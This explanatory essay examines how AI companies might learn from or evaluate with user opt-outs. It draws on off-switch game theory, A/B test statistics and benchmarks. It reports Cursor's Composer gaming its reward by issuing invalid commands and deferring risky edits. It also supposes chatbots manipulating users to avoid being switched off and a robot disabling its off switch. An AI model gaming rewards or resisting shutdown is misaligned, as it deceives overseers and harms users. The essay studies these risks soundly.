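*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a general method for learning what people want from what they do. It treats each act as a choice from a set of options, so a machine interpreting the act needs to know which options the person had and what each would have led the machine to do. With an off switch, the person can press it to stop the machine or do nothing and let it continue. A press is therefore evidence that the person wants the machine to stop.

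People make mistakes, so the method uses probabilities:

probability of choosing an option = e^(β × value of that option) ÷ the sum of the same term for every option

Here β measures how reliably people choose what is best for them. If it is zero, they choose at random.

Suppose a feature is worth +2 to 60% of users and −3 to the other 40%, while going without it is worth 0. If β is 1, users it harms switch it off 95% of the time, and users it helps switch it off 12% of the time. An opt-out therefore raises the chance that the feature was bad for that user from 40% to 84%. If the effort of opting out subtracts 1 from its value, the chance rises to 93%, because people with weak reasons are less likely to bother, so an opt-out can be stronger evidence than a click.

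Doing nothing is much harder to interpret than opting out. If everyone knows about the switch and can use it without effort, the estimated chance that the feature is bad for a user who leaves it on falls from 40% to 3%. If only a quarter of users know about the switch, it falls only to 34%. Jeon and colleagues warn that a machine may draw worse conclusions if its designers are wrong about which options people had. A company that assumed everyone had seen the switch would treat users who didn't know about it as satisfied.

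A company can also learn from the options a person passed over. Someone who switched the chatbot off when they could have given a thumbs-down or asked for shorter answers may have felt that a small correction would not be enough. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between types of feedback a "meta-choice". The company can learn from it only if the person knew about the alternatives.

### The off-switch game

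*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have reason to let a person switch it off. In the game, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to decide whether to switch it off. The robot aims to benefit the human but is uncertain whether the action would.

If the human always allows the action when it is beneficial and stops it when it is harmful, waiting is never worse for the robot than its other two moves. If the action could be either beneficial or harmful, waiting is strictly better.

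The same reasoning applies to the feature worth +2 or −3:

| What the company does | Calculation | Average value per user |
|---|---|---|
| Imposes the feature | 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 | 0 |
| Lets informed users decide | 0.6 × 2 | 1.2 |
| Lets users decide, but they err one time in five | 0.6 × 0.8 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 3 | 0.72 |
| Hides the switch, so that only 5% of harmed users turn the feature off | 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.95 × 3 | 0.06 |

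Letting people choose is worth a lot here even if they often make mistakes. A switch that few people find is worth almost nothing.

The advantage of asking users depends on how uncertain the company is. If it has good evidence that the feature helps 90% of users, imposing the feature yields 1.5 on average, while asking users who err one time in five yields 1.38. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. Their calculations assume particular patterns of uncertainty and human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls those assumptions typically unrealistic and extends the analysis to any pattern of uncertainty or error.

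"The Off-Switch Game" supports keeping the switch and learning from its use, but not penalising a model for each use. The robot in the game accepts being switched off because its goal is to benefit the human, and the human's decision shows whether the robot's action would do that. If the robot instead received a fixed penalty for every press, it could score higher by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the robot has no interests that conflict with the human's, whereas a company may profit from a feature that its users would be better off without.

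### One label for 200 replies

Opt-outs are rare and usually come long after the behaviour that caused them. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and 10,000 of them switch it off after receiving 200 replies each. The company has 10,000 labels for two million replies, and it can't tell from the labels which replies led users to opt out. Working out which of many earlier actions caused a result is called credit assignment.

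If a single bad reply drove each user away and the company penalises all 200 replies that user received, 199 of every 200 penalties fall on harmless replies. Penalising only the last reply could be worse, because the user may have just asked how to switch the chatbot off, and the company would then be training the model not to answer that question.

Opt-outs are easier to trace to a cause for Twitter notifications than for a chatbot. When someone switched notifications off, Milli and colleagues attributed the opt-out to any algorithmically chosen notification the person had seen within the previous day. Most users received fewer than one of these a day, so each opt-out was usually attributed to only one or two notifications. Someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour may get dozens of replies, and may leave because of an annoyance that has built up over weeks.

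Even refusals of single items can be rare. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) finds that, of about 7,600 YouTube users, 60% reported at most one in every thousand videos they saw. One possible reason is that the options for refusing a video take several clicks to reach.

The delay also distorts training that looks only at immediate reactions. Intrusive notifications can bring people back to a site within hours but lead them to disable notifications later, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (2022). A system that counts only the immediate response will always send a notification, because people can't open it otherwise.

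Twitter used opt-outs to evaluate its notification system but did not train on them. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Should I send this notification?* that the company tracked how many people kept notifications on during A/B tests, but that it was "less clear how to directly optimize" this number. They instead trained the system on opens, which are more frequent and easier to trace, and aimed to increase how many notifications people would open over the following days, not just whether they would open the next one. The new system sent fewer notifications than the existing one, and people opened a larger share of them while using Twitter about as much as before.

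### Who leaves, and why

With enough data, a company might find patterns without knowing which reply drove each person away. If closing offers appeared in 30% of replies to users who left but only 20% of replies to other users, the company would have reason to suspect the offers. However, the two groups may also differ in other ways.

Many people opt out for reasons unrelated to the model's answers. For example, 10,000 people might opt out, 6,000 because of a price rise, 2,500 because of privacy concerns, 1,000 because of a new layout and only 500 because they disliked the answers. Training on all 10,000 opt-outs would penalise answers that 9,500 people had no complaint about.

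If these other reasons were unrelated to what people asked, the errors would tend to cancel out in a large dataset. But people who worry about privacy may be more likely to leave after discussing their health. The model could then associate medical answers with people leaving and become vague about medicine, even though the real problem was how the company stored the conversation.

The company's choices can create similar patterns. *CoNRec* notes that the next item a person rejects depends more on what the system shows them than on what they dislike. If a search engine shows AI summaries mainly for medical questions, most people who turn them off will have just seen a medical one.

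People who leave may also have different tastes from those who stay. If 1% of users leave because they hate the chatbot's jokes and the other 99% enjoy them, removing the jokes makes the product worse for almost everyone. Once the objectors have left, the next round of training data comes only from people who tolerate the product, so the opt-out rate may fall even though the company has fixed nothing.

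The selection problem is worst for flattery. In the earlier example of two chatbots, the flattering one harmed far more people but had the lower opt-out rate. Training the blunt chatbot to reduce opt-outs would push it toward flattery.

### Fewer opt-outs without a better product

A company can lower its opt-out rate by improving a feature, discouraging people from turning it off or making the switch harder to find. In the earlier model, the rate falls from 1% to 0.5% if either the feature harms half as many users or half as many of the harmed users know about the switch. A training signal based on the rate would reward both changes equally.

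A chatbot trained to reduce opt-outs can't move the opt-out button in a settings menu, but it can affect whether people press it. It might give vague answers to questions about switching it off, warn people that they will lose their history, or respond to a farewell by hinting that it has one more thing to say. A product team with the same target can also move the button.

Training on user reactions has already produced behaviour of this kind in a deployed model. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model Composer on how users respond to it, and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in an A/B test, the training reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and increased the share of the model's edits that remained in users' code by 2.28%.

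But Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor was discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid tool command, so Composer began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it was not penalized for code it did not write. Cursor noticed the second problem because it was monitoring how often the model edited code. Cursor changed the scoring to correct both problems.

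Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done. That is persuasive for programming, where people soon notice unfinished work, but less so for a chatbot that discourages people from leaving, because successful manipulation reduces complaints as well as opt-outs.

### Learning from people who refused

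Some people opt out because they don't want the company to learn from them. If the company trains a model on what they did just before opting out, it learns from them anyway. Jeon and colleagues see an opportunity in the information people "leak" about what they want, even when they switch a machine off in a panic. But someone who switched off a chatbot's memory for privacy might distrust a company that used this information.

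Training a model on opt-outs intrudes much more than counting them, because the company needs the conversations that came before each opt-out rather than just a total. Those conversations may be exactly what the person wanted to keep private.

If someone has already refused to let the company train on their conversations, a company that respects this can't link their opt-out to any of the AI's replies. It could ask other people, as they opt out, whether it may use their most recent conversation. Those who care most about privacy would probably say no, so the training data would underrepresent them. Asking for consent has this drawback, but the alternative is to override people's refusals in order to learn from them.

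### Reasons and easier refusals

These problems are serious enough to rule out a simple penalty for every opt-out. But training without opt-outs isn't neutral, because the company will still use thumbs-ups and return visits. It may be possible to correct the flaws in the opt-out data instead.

One repair is to penalise the model only when people say they left because of its answers. Video recommendation offers a precedent. *USM* (2024) notes that user signals often fail to explain why someone likes or dislikes a video. It describes training a model to predict people's answers to short surveys in the video feed, then using those predictions in the recommender. No company appears to have published a test of this repair using opt-outs from a deployed chatbot.

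Asking people why they opted out helps separate the different causes, but it doesn't identify which replies were responsible. If a fifth of the 10,000 leavers gave a reason and 5% of those blamed the answers, the company would have 100 useful labels, each still covering 200 replies. To narrow this down, the company could ask people to point to the reply that bothered them. Jeon and colleagues discuss a similar idea, in which a person picks out the best part of a machine's behaviour, but only as a hypothetical.

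Ignoring opt-outs that come without a reason would also create a loophole like the one Composer exploited, because the model would face no penalty for behaviour that makes people opt out without comment. Requiring everyone to give a reason would close the loophole but make opting out harder.

Another fix is to make refusing easier. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) used automated accounts to fill YouTube homepages with videos on a particular topic, then tried to get rid of them. The "Not interested" button worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations on average, but 44% of the people they surveyed did not know it existed. The study tested a deployed recommender, but it did not measure whether one account's refusals improved YouTube for other people.

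The best evidence that a company can train a language model on refusals comes from another Cursor product, Tab, which suggests what a programmer might type next. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and users accept or reject each suggestion as it appears. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance that the user accepts is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

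0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After this kind of training, the deployed model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, people accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) with fewer interruptions.

Each rejection of a code suggestion is weaker evidence than an opt-out that takes effort, but there are far more rejections, and each one refers to a single suggestion. Programmers can also judge a suggestion quickly because they usually know what they were about to write, whereas a person asking for advice about a quarrel can't check the answer that way. Letting chatbot users reject a single reply with one tap would solve much of the credit assignment problem, but it would not make them reject flattery they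 don't recognise.

### Asking again later

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting people's judgements after they have seen the consequences. An immediate rating depends partly on what a person expects to happen, so a chatbot can raise the rating by making the person too optimistic, which it can't do once they know the outcome.

The researchers simulated outcomes because waiting for real ones would be slow, and some advice would do harm in the meantime. An AI model played a customer who talked to a shopping chatbot and decided whether to buy something. The simulation then revealed whether the product met the customer's needs, and the AI customer said afterwards which of two conversations it preferred. The researchers trained some small open models on these judgements and others on judgements made before the outcome was known.

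During training on immediate judgements, customers' satisfaction rose while the value of their decisions fell. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. The model trained on immediate judgements falsely said that two of the products had it, while the model trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of training on 200 people, who chose products with a chatbot's help, rated it, learned whether their purchase met their requirements and rated it again:

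| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same first ratings but clearly different second ratings, so an exit button at the time of the first ratings would probably not have distinguished them.

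This laboratory study used imaginary purchases and prewritten chatbot replies, and the researchers did not test the method on a deployed product. Success was also easy to judge, because a television either has 8K resolution or does not, whereas someone wrongly told they were blameless in a quarrel may still believe it a month later. On a general sycophancy test, where lower scores are better, hindsight training improved the original model's score only from 0.685 to 0.667.

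A company could ask a random sample of users about their choice to opt out or keep the feature again after a month. This would identify some people who regretted switching off something useful, and some who had kept something they later found harmful. The company would need permission to contact people who had left, and might have replaced the model by the time they answered.

### Learning from complaints

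A written complaint usually follows the faulty reply and often explains what was wrong with it, so it requires much less guesswork than an opt-out. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked AI models to improve 1,000 replies that users had complained about in real conversations, with and without seeing the complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one.

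An AI judge decided whether each problem had been fixed, but on these real conversations it agreed only weakly with human reviewers (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The result is more reliable for a second set of replies, in which the researchers had planted known errors. On those replies, the judge's agreement with human reviewers was 0.81, and complaints raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the small model's from 43% to 78%.

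Not every complaint should change the model for everyone. The researchers' filter classified only 47.9% of the complaints as ones that would apply to all users who asked the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan, the chatbot should remember this for that person without defaulting to vegan recipes for everyone who asks for pasta.

The experiment showed that complaints help a model repair a particular reply, but it did not show that training on complaints produces a better model. An earlier study, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), trained models on feedback from conversations, and the models improved on one benchmark but not on a harder one.

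Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that poor evaluation has hidden some of the benefit. They had an AI judge choose between the two revisions in real conversations where only the one based on the complaint had fixed the problem. The judge chose the corrected reply only 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. A company that relied on such a judge could discard useful complaints.

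Few tests have been run on deployed models, and those are only partly relevant. Composer's training reduced dissatisfied follow-ups, but it used several kinds of user response, so the result does not show the effect of complaints alone. Meta's model of written feedback predicted only whether someone would comment and did not use what they wrote, and Nie and colleagues did not keep it for choosing training examples.

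## Using opt-outs to evaluate a product

Twitter's approach to notification opt-outs falls between training on them and ignoring them. A company builds the product using other signals, then checks the opt-out rate to see whether something has gone wrong.

### Why the check works better outside training

Every measure of a product contains errors, and choosing versions by their scores favours those whose errors raise their scores. Suppose a team scores many versions of a chatbot by thumbs-ups, and half of the variation in scores comes from real differences in quality and half from error. A version that scores 10 points above average is then, on average, only about 5 points better, and the other 5 points are error. A second measure, whose errors are unrelated to those of the first, will on average show the true 5-point gain. If the team starts choosing versions by the second measure too, that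 measure will also overstate the gain.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots for unwanted behaviour, such as flattery or attempts to prolong a conversation. In May 2026 it published 969 opening messages that tend to provoke such behaviour, but withheld 229 longer conversations to check whether models improved only on the published material. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, both released that September, had the lowest rates of unwanted behaviour on both sets. Their improvement was therefore not limited to messages that their developers could have trained them on.

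Opt-outs are a useful second measure only if their errors differ from the first measure's. A person may reply to a chatbot's offers of more help at the end of its replies and later switch them off in irritation, so opt-outs can reveal a fault that the message count misses. But flattery tends to raise thumbs-ups and lower opt-outs, so both measures make the product look better than it is, and keeping one of them out of training doesn't help.

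A measure can also lose its value even if it is never used in training. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, distinguish four ways a platform can pursue a metric: as a company-wide goal, as a team's target over 6 to 12 months, as a test that decides whether a new feature launches, or as part of the formula that ranks content. A company could exclude opt-outs from the formula but still promote managers for reducing them, which would give those managers a reason to make the opt-out setting hard to find.

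Even an honest team can mistake chance for progress. If it tests 20 changes that have no real effect, each with a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to reduce opt-outs (1 − 0.975²⁰). If the team launches the apparent winners, it will report progress it hasn't made. These errors build up more slowly than in training, because a team makes perhaps a few dozen launch decisions a year, while training adjusts a model many thousands of times. To slow them further, the company could have people outside the product team measure opt-outs, and treat a rise as a reason to investigate rather than to cut someone's bonus.

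### Designing the test

Suppose the company with the chatbot wants to know whether a new version of its closing offers bothers people more than the old one. It could proceed as follows:

1. Before starting, it decides how long the test will last and how large a rise in opt-outs would trigger an investigation.
2. It gives both versions the same off switch, in the same place, with the same wording and number of steps.
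3. It assigns users to the two versions at random. To find out whether people want the offers at all, it also randomises the default, or asks a further group to choose without one.
4. It records whether each person switched off all the offers or only some, and whether they later switched them back on. People who abandon the chatbot stay in the count.
5. It asks random samples of those who opted out and those who did not why they made their choice.
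6. It reports the results separately for groups such as new users, heavy users and teenagers.

The second step matters because small changes to a switch can greatly affect how much people use it. Cunningham and colleagues report that one platform raised the use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them easier to find or prompting people to use them.

Meta's experience with hiding "like" counts shows why the default needs testing too. According to an internal document quoted in a lawsuit, only 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. About a third of users apparently went along with either setting. The other 65% switched the counts back on, so people can opt out in large numbers when they miss something.

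Counting the users who switch the offers back on helps to separate lasting objections from brief ones. If 430 of 43,000 users switch the offers off and 130 of those users switch them back on within a month, the company should report both the original opt-out rate of 1.0% and the remaining 0.7%. It should also check that the 130 made the change themselves, since an update may have reset their choice.

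### How many users the test needs

Opt-outs are so rare that a reliable comparison takes a lot of people. If p₁ is the old opt-out rate and p₂ the new one, the standard approximation is:

users per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting a difference of the stated size. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two rates. For a rise from 1.0% to 1.2%:

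7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.012 × 0.988) ÷ 0.002² = 7.84 × 0.021756 ÷ 0.000004 ≈ 42,600

The company therefore needs about 43,000 users for each version, and the result depends on the difference between roughly 430 opt-outs and 516. Smaller changes are much harder to detect:

| Rise in opt-out rate | Users needed per version |
|---|---|
| 1.0% to 2.0% | 2,300 |
| 1.0% to 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 1.0% to 1.2% | 43,000 |
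| 1.0% to 1.1% | 163,000 |

Asking people directly requires far fewer users than comparing opt-out rates. In an earlier example, a feature made 20% of users worse off but only 1% opted out. If a new version made 24% worse off, the opt-out rate would rise to 1.2%. If a screen required everyone to choose "Keep" or "Turn off", the company would compare 20% with 24%, which takes only about 1,700 users per version. A small firm could run this test, whereas comparing opt-out rates suits companies with millions of users.

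Reporting results by group requires even more people in the test. If teenagers are a tenth of users, the company needs 430,000 people per version to detect the same rise among teenagers alone. Without results by group, the company could miss a large effect on a small group. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a 1% change across all users may really be a 10% change for a tenth of them.

The people at greatest risk may be too few to noticeably change the overall opt-out rate. OpenAI found that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If a new version drove all of them to opt out and changed nothing else, the rate would rise from 1.0% to 1.15%, and a test with 43,000 users per version would miss the rise more than 40% of the time. If only a fifth of them opted out, which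 is more plausible for people attached to a product, the company would need about 1.75 million users per version to detect the rise reliably.

### What platforms learned from other signals

Social media companies have years of experience with measures other than engagement, though they have published little about it. Cunningham and colleagues brought together 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms, to compare what they knew. Some of the group's conclusions rest on published or leaked documents, and others only on what participants reported.

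Most platforms found that no more than a few percent of people used controls such as "see less like this", but their choices often agreed with other evidence of quality. At Facebook, negative reactions were only about 0.5% as common as positive ones. When the company used the negative reactions to predict which posts people would dislike, and ranked posts accordingly, its survey measure of whether posts were "worth your time" rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

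This supports the claim in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) that the settings users choose are the most robust evidence of what they value over time. But the evidence is about posts, which people can judge one at a time, and it may not extend to a chatbot whose flattery they mistake for impartial advice. Users can also manipulate controls. Twitter users reported posts strategically to promote their own causes, and opponents of AI could similarly organise mass opt-outs.

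A company can also survey a random sample of users, but most changes to a feed barely affect overall satisfaction. Measures of wellbeing typically move by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. To detect a shift of 0.05, a company needs about 6,300 completed surveys per version (2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.05²), or 126,000 invitations if one person in twenty replies. Questions about a single post or answer are more sensitive, but the responses depend heavily on wording. Several participants said people rarely rate anything below 4 on a five-point scale.

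The short-term effect of a product change can reverse over time. Facebook removed some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, viewing fell by 0.5% over three weeks, then recovered and rose within three months. An opt-out test that ends after two weeks could therefore be misleading in either direction.

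### Regret, finished tasks and return visits

Asking people later whether they regret using a product can reveal harm that they could not see at the time. In the earlier shopping experiment, ratings of the misleading chatbot fell sharply once people learned what they had bought. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose asking volunteers about regret and progress towards their goals days or weeks after a conversation. They would use the answers for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers had validated them.

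People still have to find out that something went wrong before they can regret using a product, and those who do regret it may not answer a survey from the company that made it.

Task completion is a better measure where success is easy to see, such as whether code runs or whether an assistant booked a table. It works less well for advice, where a person can leave with a clear answer that is wrong. It also doesn't measure whether the user wanted help. Someone who prefers to write for themselves may opt out of a writing assistant even if it completes every task.

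Return visits are easy to count and give some evidence of a product's value. Jonathan Stray, a researcher who worked with Cunningham, argues in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that people who keep returning to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. But people also return out of habit or loneliness.

Returning after a break is stronger evidence that someone values a product than visiting daily, because the habit has had time to weaken. In the Facebook deactivation experiment, people who had spent four weeks away used the mobile app less afterward than they had before. An AI company could similarly pause a feature for volunteers, send no reminders, and count how many switch it back on. Because people would have to act to keep the feature, inertia would reduce the number who keep it, whereas with an opt-out inertia increases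 that number.

### Predicting satisfaction with AI Overviews

Few people answer surveys, so companies try to infer satisfaction from what all their users do. Wang, Shi and colleagues tested this on AI-written search summaries in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (November 2026). They used 6,589 searches by about 5,400 users of an unnamed company's search engine. A pop-up had asked these users to rate the summary from 1 to 5.

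The same behaviour can have opposite meanings. Someone who spends a long time on a website after reading a summary may have found the summary useless, or it may have made them curious about something else. The researchers therefore had a language model consider each act in context before predicting the rating. The model used data on how long the summary and other results were on screen, which links the person opened and what they searched for next, but not on opt-outs.

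After training on 80% of the searches, the model predicted people's ratings for the rest with a correlation of 0.46 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and an average error of 1.08 points. In a version without the extra training, removing the behavioural data lowered the correlation from 0.41 to 0.35. Behavioural data therefore improves the predictions, but most of the differences between people's ratings remain unexplained. The method could be good enough to compare averages over millions of searches, but it is far too weak to tell whether a particular person was satisfied.

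Satisfaction was also only weakly related to whether a summary was faithful to its sources. Four automated measures of faithfulness correlated with the ratings at only 0.03 to 0.08. Those measures make mistakes, but the result fits the earlier evidence that people can be content with an answer without knowing whether it is right.

Wang and colleagues suggest using predicted satisfaction, an evaluation signal, as a reward for training AI summaries. A system trained this way could learn to write summaries that discourage further searching whether or not they answered the question. The company would need a separate measure to detect this.

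### Testing the chatbot instead of its users

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test conversations, can detect harmful behaviour that users enjoy. A company can also run them before anyone uses the product. An early example, *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), uses 660 prompts to test for six kinds of manipulation, including sycophancy and attempts to keep users talking.

*EUDAIMONIA* tested 26 models against a written code of conduct. Its opening messages came from real conversations with ChatGPT, though Huang and colleagues had a model rewrite two-thirds of them. Across all the models, 54% of the checks for unsolicited praise found it. But xAI cut the overall violation rate of its Grok models from 67.3% to 13.8% in 19 months, so companies can reduce such behaviour quickly. These percentages do not describe everyday use, because the researchers chose messages that had already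 led at least one older model to misbehave.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes the broadest of these tests, in which ten leading models took part in 48,540 conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. The models showed desired behaviour in 68.7% of the evaluations of it, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the evaluations of that. An AI judge scored the conversations, and a majority of experts agreed with its verdict in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

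Benchmarks substitute their designers' judgement for the user's. The *EUDAIMONIA* code counts it as a violation when a chatbot uses "we" to mean humanity, though many users would not mind. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment, avoids much of this disagreement by simulating extreme cases, in which users cut themselves off from other people and come to depend almost entirely on the chatbot. Few would defend a chatbot that encouraged this, but the test leaves out milder cases, where users and researchers are most likely to disagree.

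A benchmark can show that a chatbot flatters people, but not what happens to them afterwards. A company could use a benchmark to find a suspicious behaviour, then remove it for a random group of users and compare that group's later regret, task completion and opt-outs with everyone else's.

### What companies say they measure

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It says, "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." The company also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

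These two aims can conflict. A person who has solved a problem may not need ChatGPT again for a month, while someone who depends on it for comfort returns every day. OpenAI gave no figures for how often people accomplish what they came for and did not explain how it measures this. Two months later, it set a numerical goal for daily users in the memo that accompanied its "Code Orange". The public statement may have been sincere, but staff could be held to the numerical goal, which was about return visits.

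Meta's researchers named engagement as their goal more directly. OpenAI's published figure on emotional attachment is more informative than Google's count of people who see AI Overviews, because it measures a possible harm.

### Proposals to make companies publish more

California requires businesses that handle the personal data of at least 10 million consumers a year to publish how many requests they received to stop selling or sharing it, according to Prighter's *Requirements for Businesses Collecting Large Amounts of Personal Information*. A similar rule could require companies to report how many people switch off each AI feature.

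Opt-out counts reported under California's privacy law reveal little on their own. Paramount's *CCPA Metrics 2025* lists 9,456 opt-outs, all granted, but not how many people could have opted out. Outsiders have used such reports mainly to check compliance. National Law Review's *What Percentage of Do Not Sell Requests Do Retailers Deny Each Year*, for example, reported in 2021 that large retailers refused 1.7% of requests on average.

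Publishing opt-out rates could also make a company with a prominent switch look worse than a rival that hid its own, which would give both a new reason to make opting out harder. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring companies to publish how many users had the feature, what share of them saw the switch and what steps they needed to take to use it. A better option would be to require companies to offer a random sample of users a direct choice and publish the results. Under either approach, a flattering chatbot could still look better than a blunt one.

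*Better Feeds* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) proposes that platforms disclose the metrics they use to judge their product teams. These metrics would be more direct evidence of incentives than an opt-out rate is. But a company could truthfully list 30 metrics without revealing which one decides promotions. The Office of the Minnesota Attorney General has found that broad reporting requirements often have no material impact. A narrower rule that required companies to disclose the results managers relied on for each major launch would be harder to satisfy with a list.

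The same group wants platforms to keep some users on an older design for at least 12 months, publish how they compare with everyone else and let an independent auditor check the results. Facebook's two-year reversal is a good reason to wait that long. For chatbots, though, a year without updates could leave people with a model that lacks important safety fixes. It would be safer to update the model for everyone and withhold only one feature, such as memory or closing offers, from the comparison group.

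Minnesota has gone further with social media. Minnesota Statutes' *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) requires platforms to describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users and publish its effects on how much people view or engage with content they consider low quality or have said they don't want. Extending this to AI products would make many unpublished A/B tests public.

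Companies might respond by running fewer experiments, which would leave everyone knowing less. They could not easily avoid the requirements by running smaller ones, because a test with just under 500 users per version could reliably detect a rise in opt-outs from 1% only if the rate reached about 3.7%. There is also a legal objection. While Minnesota was considering its rules, *Minnesota Bills Miss the Mark and Could Leave Users in Dark*, a post on the technology industry blog Project DisCo, called the transparency requirements overbearing and warned that the bills raised serious free-speech concerns.

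Anderson and colleagues make the more modest proposal that AI companies offer an optional mode designed for users' long-term wellbeing, and disclose whether each mode aims at engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. Because users would choose the wellbeing mode and could override its advice, it would be less paternalistic than changing the chatbot for everyone. But if as few people chose it as chose to hide their like counts, more than 99% would stay with the default.
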